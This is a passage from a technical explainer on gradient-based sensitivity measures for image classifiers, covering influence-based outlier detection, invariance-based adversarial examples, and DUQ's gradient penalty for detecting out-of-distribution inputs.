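The two sides are equal for the best direction $h$ if small changes to the input can shift the probabilities in every possible way. With two classes, that requires only a nonzero gradient. With ten classes, there are nine independent ways to shift the probabilities, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels to change, so equality is likely. The measure then depends only on the label's probability, so making it independent of units has removed the gradient's contribution. At $A$ it is $0.119/0.881 = 0.135$ in any units.

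Shu and Zhu do not mention this, but one of their observations fits it. On CIFAR-10, the influence values for changes to the image showed quite a similar pattern to those for changes to all the weights. If both sets of values reduce to $(1 - p_y)/p_y$, they should be the same.

This matters for interpreting their outlier experiment. They made unusual digits by overlapping two MNIST digits from different classes and giving each image one of the two labels at random. They added 2,700 of these to the 54,000 normal training images, trained two large convolutional networks further, and ranked the images by the influence measure and by the norm of the loss gradient. The two rankings had almost the same curves of detection rate against false-alarm rate, but the influence measure had clearly better precision at a given detection rate, which matters because fewer than 5% of the images were outliers.

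This supports using the measure to clean a training set. This version requires each image's assigned label, so it cannot be used on a new input whose label is unknown. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, which is to rank the images by their loss. If the formula above holds, that would give the same order as the influence measure without computing any gradients.

A less drastic way to deal with units is to multiply each column of the Jacobian by a typical variation of that input, such as sensor noise. If both inputs of the small network have noise of 0.1, the columns of the logit Jacobian at $A$ become 0.3 and 0.4 long, and the norm is 0.5. In the smaller units, the noise in $x_2$ is 100 and the derivative is 0.004, so the column is still 0.4 long. The scaled norm still depends on how strongly the network responds, and it measures the typical effect of noise. However, someone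 has to choose the typical variation, and an attacker's changes need not stay within it.

### Changes that the network ignores

Even an accurate gradient may be small because the network fails to respond to changes that matter. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a classifier has ten logits, so there are always at least 774 independent directions in which small changes leave the logits the same to first order. This is harmless if those changes only affect the style of a digit, but the Jacobian does not show which changes should matter.

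Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input whose true class has changed while the network's output has not. To find such inputs, they built a classifier that can run in reverse. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers. The first few are the logits, and the rest don't affect the decision. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image.

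The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. The method could give almost any digit or ImageNet photograph the content of another class without changing the output. The network classified ImageNet images about as well as VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient-based search also found images with nearly matching logits for an ordinary ImageNet network.

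A second experiment suggests why training allows this. Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to the border of each MNIST training digit, and its position revealed the digit's class. An ordinary network made no errors on such images, but misclassified 74% of them when the researchers removed the pixel, although the digits were still readable. The usual loss rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label, but doesn't push it to use the rest. A revised loss penalises the network if a second classifier can read the class from the unused numbers. This reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57% to 35%.

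A small Jacobian therefore does not prove that a decision is sound, and trying to make it smaller can do harm. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers.

*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) found a similar drawback in networks that learn to solve problems on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. With ordinary training, one type of network wrongly changed a label on 2.91% of pairs of graphs whose correct labels were the same. Training it to ignore harmless changes reduced this to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unedited graphs. But the training also made the network less responsive to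 new pieces that changed the correct answer when attached to a graph. A test that edited only the original part of the graph would have missed this, because the network remained sensitive to those edits.

The search for changes that a network ignores can be done without gradients. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible from a starting image but produce the same response in a chosen unit. People and other networks then classify these images, which tests whether the ignored changes affect their classifications.

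### Penalising too little sensitivity

If a network can lose too much sensitivity, one can try to prevent it during training. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, did this to improve out-of-distribution detection. Their classifier, DUQ, replaces the softmax with distances. It maps an input $x$ to features $f(x)$, multiplies them by a matrix $W_c$ for each class, and compares the result with a learned centre $e_c$:

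$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in $e_c$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly $K_c$ falls with distance. The label is the class with the highest $K_c$, and a detector flags the input if that value is low. The detector fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a normal one, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse.

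They therefore added a penalty that pushes the gradient towards a length of 1 at the training images:

$$\lambda \left( \Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The two-sided penalty rises when the gradient is too long or too short. A one-sided penalty, $\lambda \max(0, \|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\|^2 - 1)$, applies only when the gradient is too long. A network whose output doesn't depend on its input would therefore incur no one-sided penalty, but a two-sided penalty of $\lambda$. On a simple two-dimensional problem, DUQ was wrongly confident far from the data when trained with no penalty or a one-sided one. With the two-sided penalty, it was confident only near the data.

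The table shows how well detectors separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 | 94.2% |
| DUQ with the two-sided penalty | 0.927 | 93.2% |
| One softmax network | 0.906 | 94.1% |
| Five softmax networks combined | 0.933 | 95.2% |

The penalty made a large difference to DUQ, but the gain over an ordinary softmax network was small and came with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. The penalty also raised the time for one pass through the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. On a second test, with photographs of clothing as the normal data and MNIST digits as the unfamiliar data, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, and a strong one lowered it to 0.934 or less.

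Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the penalty works. It controls the gradient of a single number, so it acts in only one direction at each training image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the network can still be completely insensitive in all the directions perpendicular to the gradient. They note that collapse seems mathematically possible even with the penalty.

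*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) raised a different objection. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $x + g(x)$, and forcing the gradient of a block to have length 1 can push $g$ towards zero, so that the block does nothing. DUQ applies its penalty to the final output, not to each block, and its 93.2% accuracy shows that its blocks had learned something useful. The rival method limits the spectral norms of the weight matrices instead. If this keeps $g$ from changing by more than $\alpha < 1$ times the change in its input, the triangle inequality gives

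$$\|x + g(x) - x' - g(x')\| \ge (1 - \alpha)\,\|x - x'\|$$

Such a block cannot map two different inputs to the same features, in any direction.

Preserving every difference is not always desirable either. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a task in which the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, while $x_2$ stays close to zero in all the training data. If a new input has $x_2 = 1000$, the network should flag it when $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but should ignore $x_2$ when it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so someone who knows what the variable means has to decide how sensitive the network should be to it.
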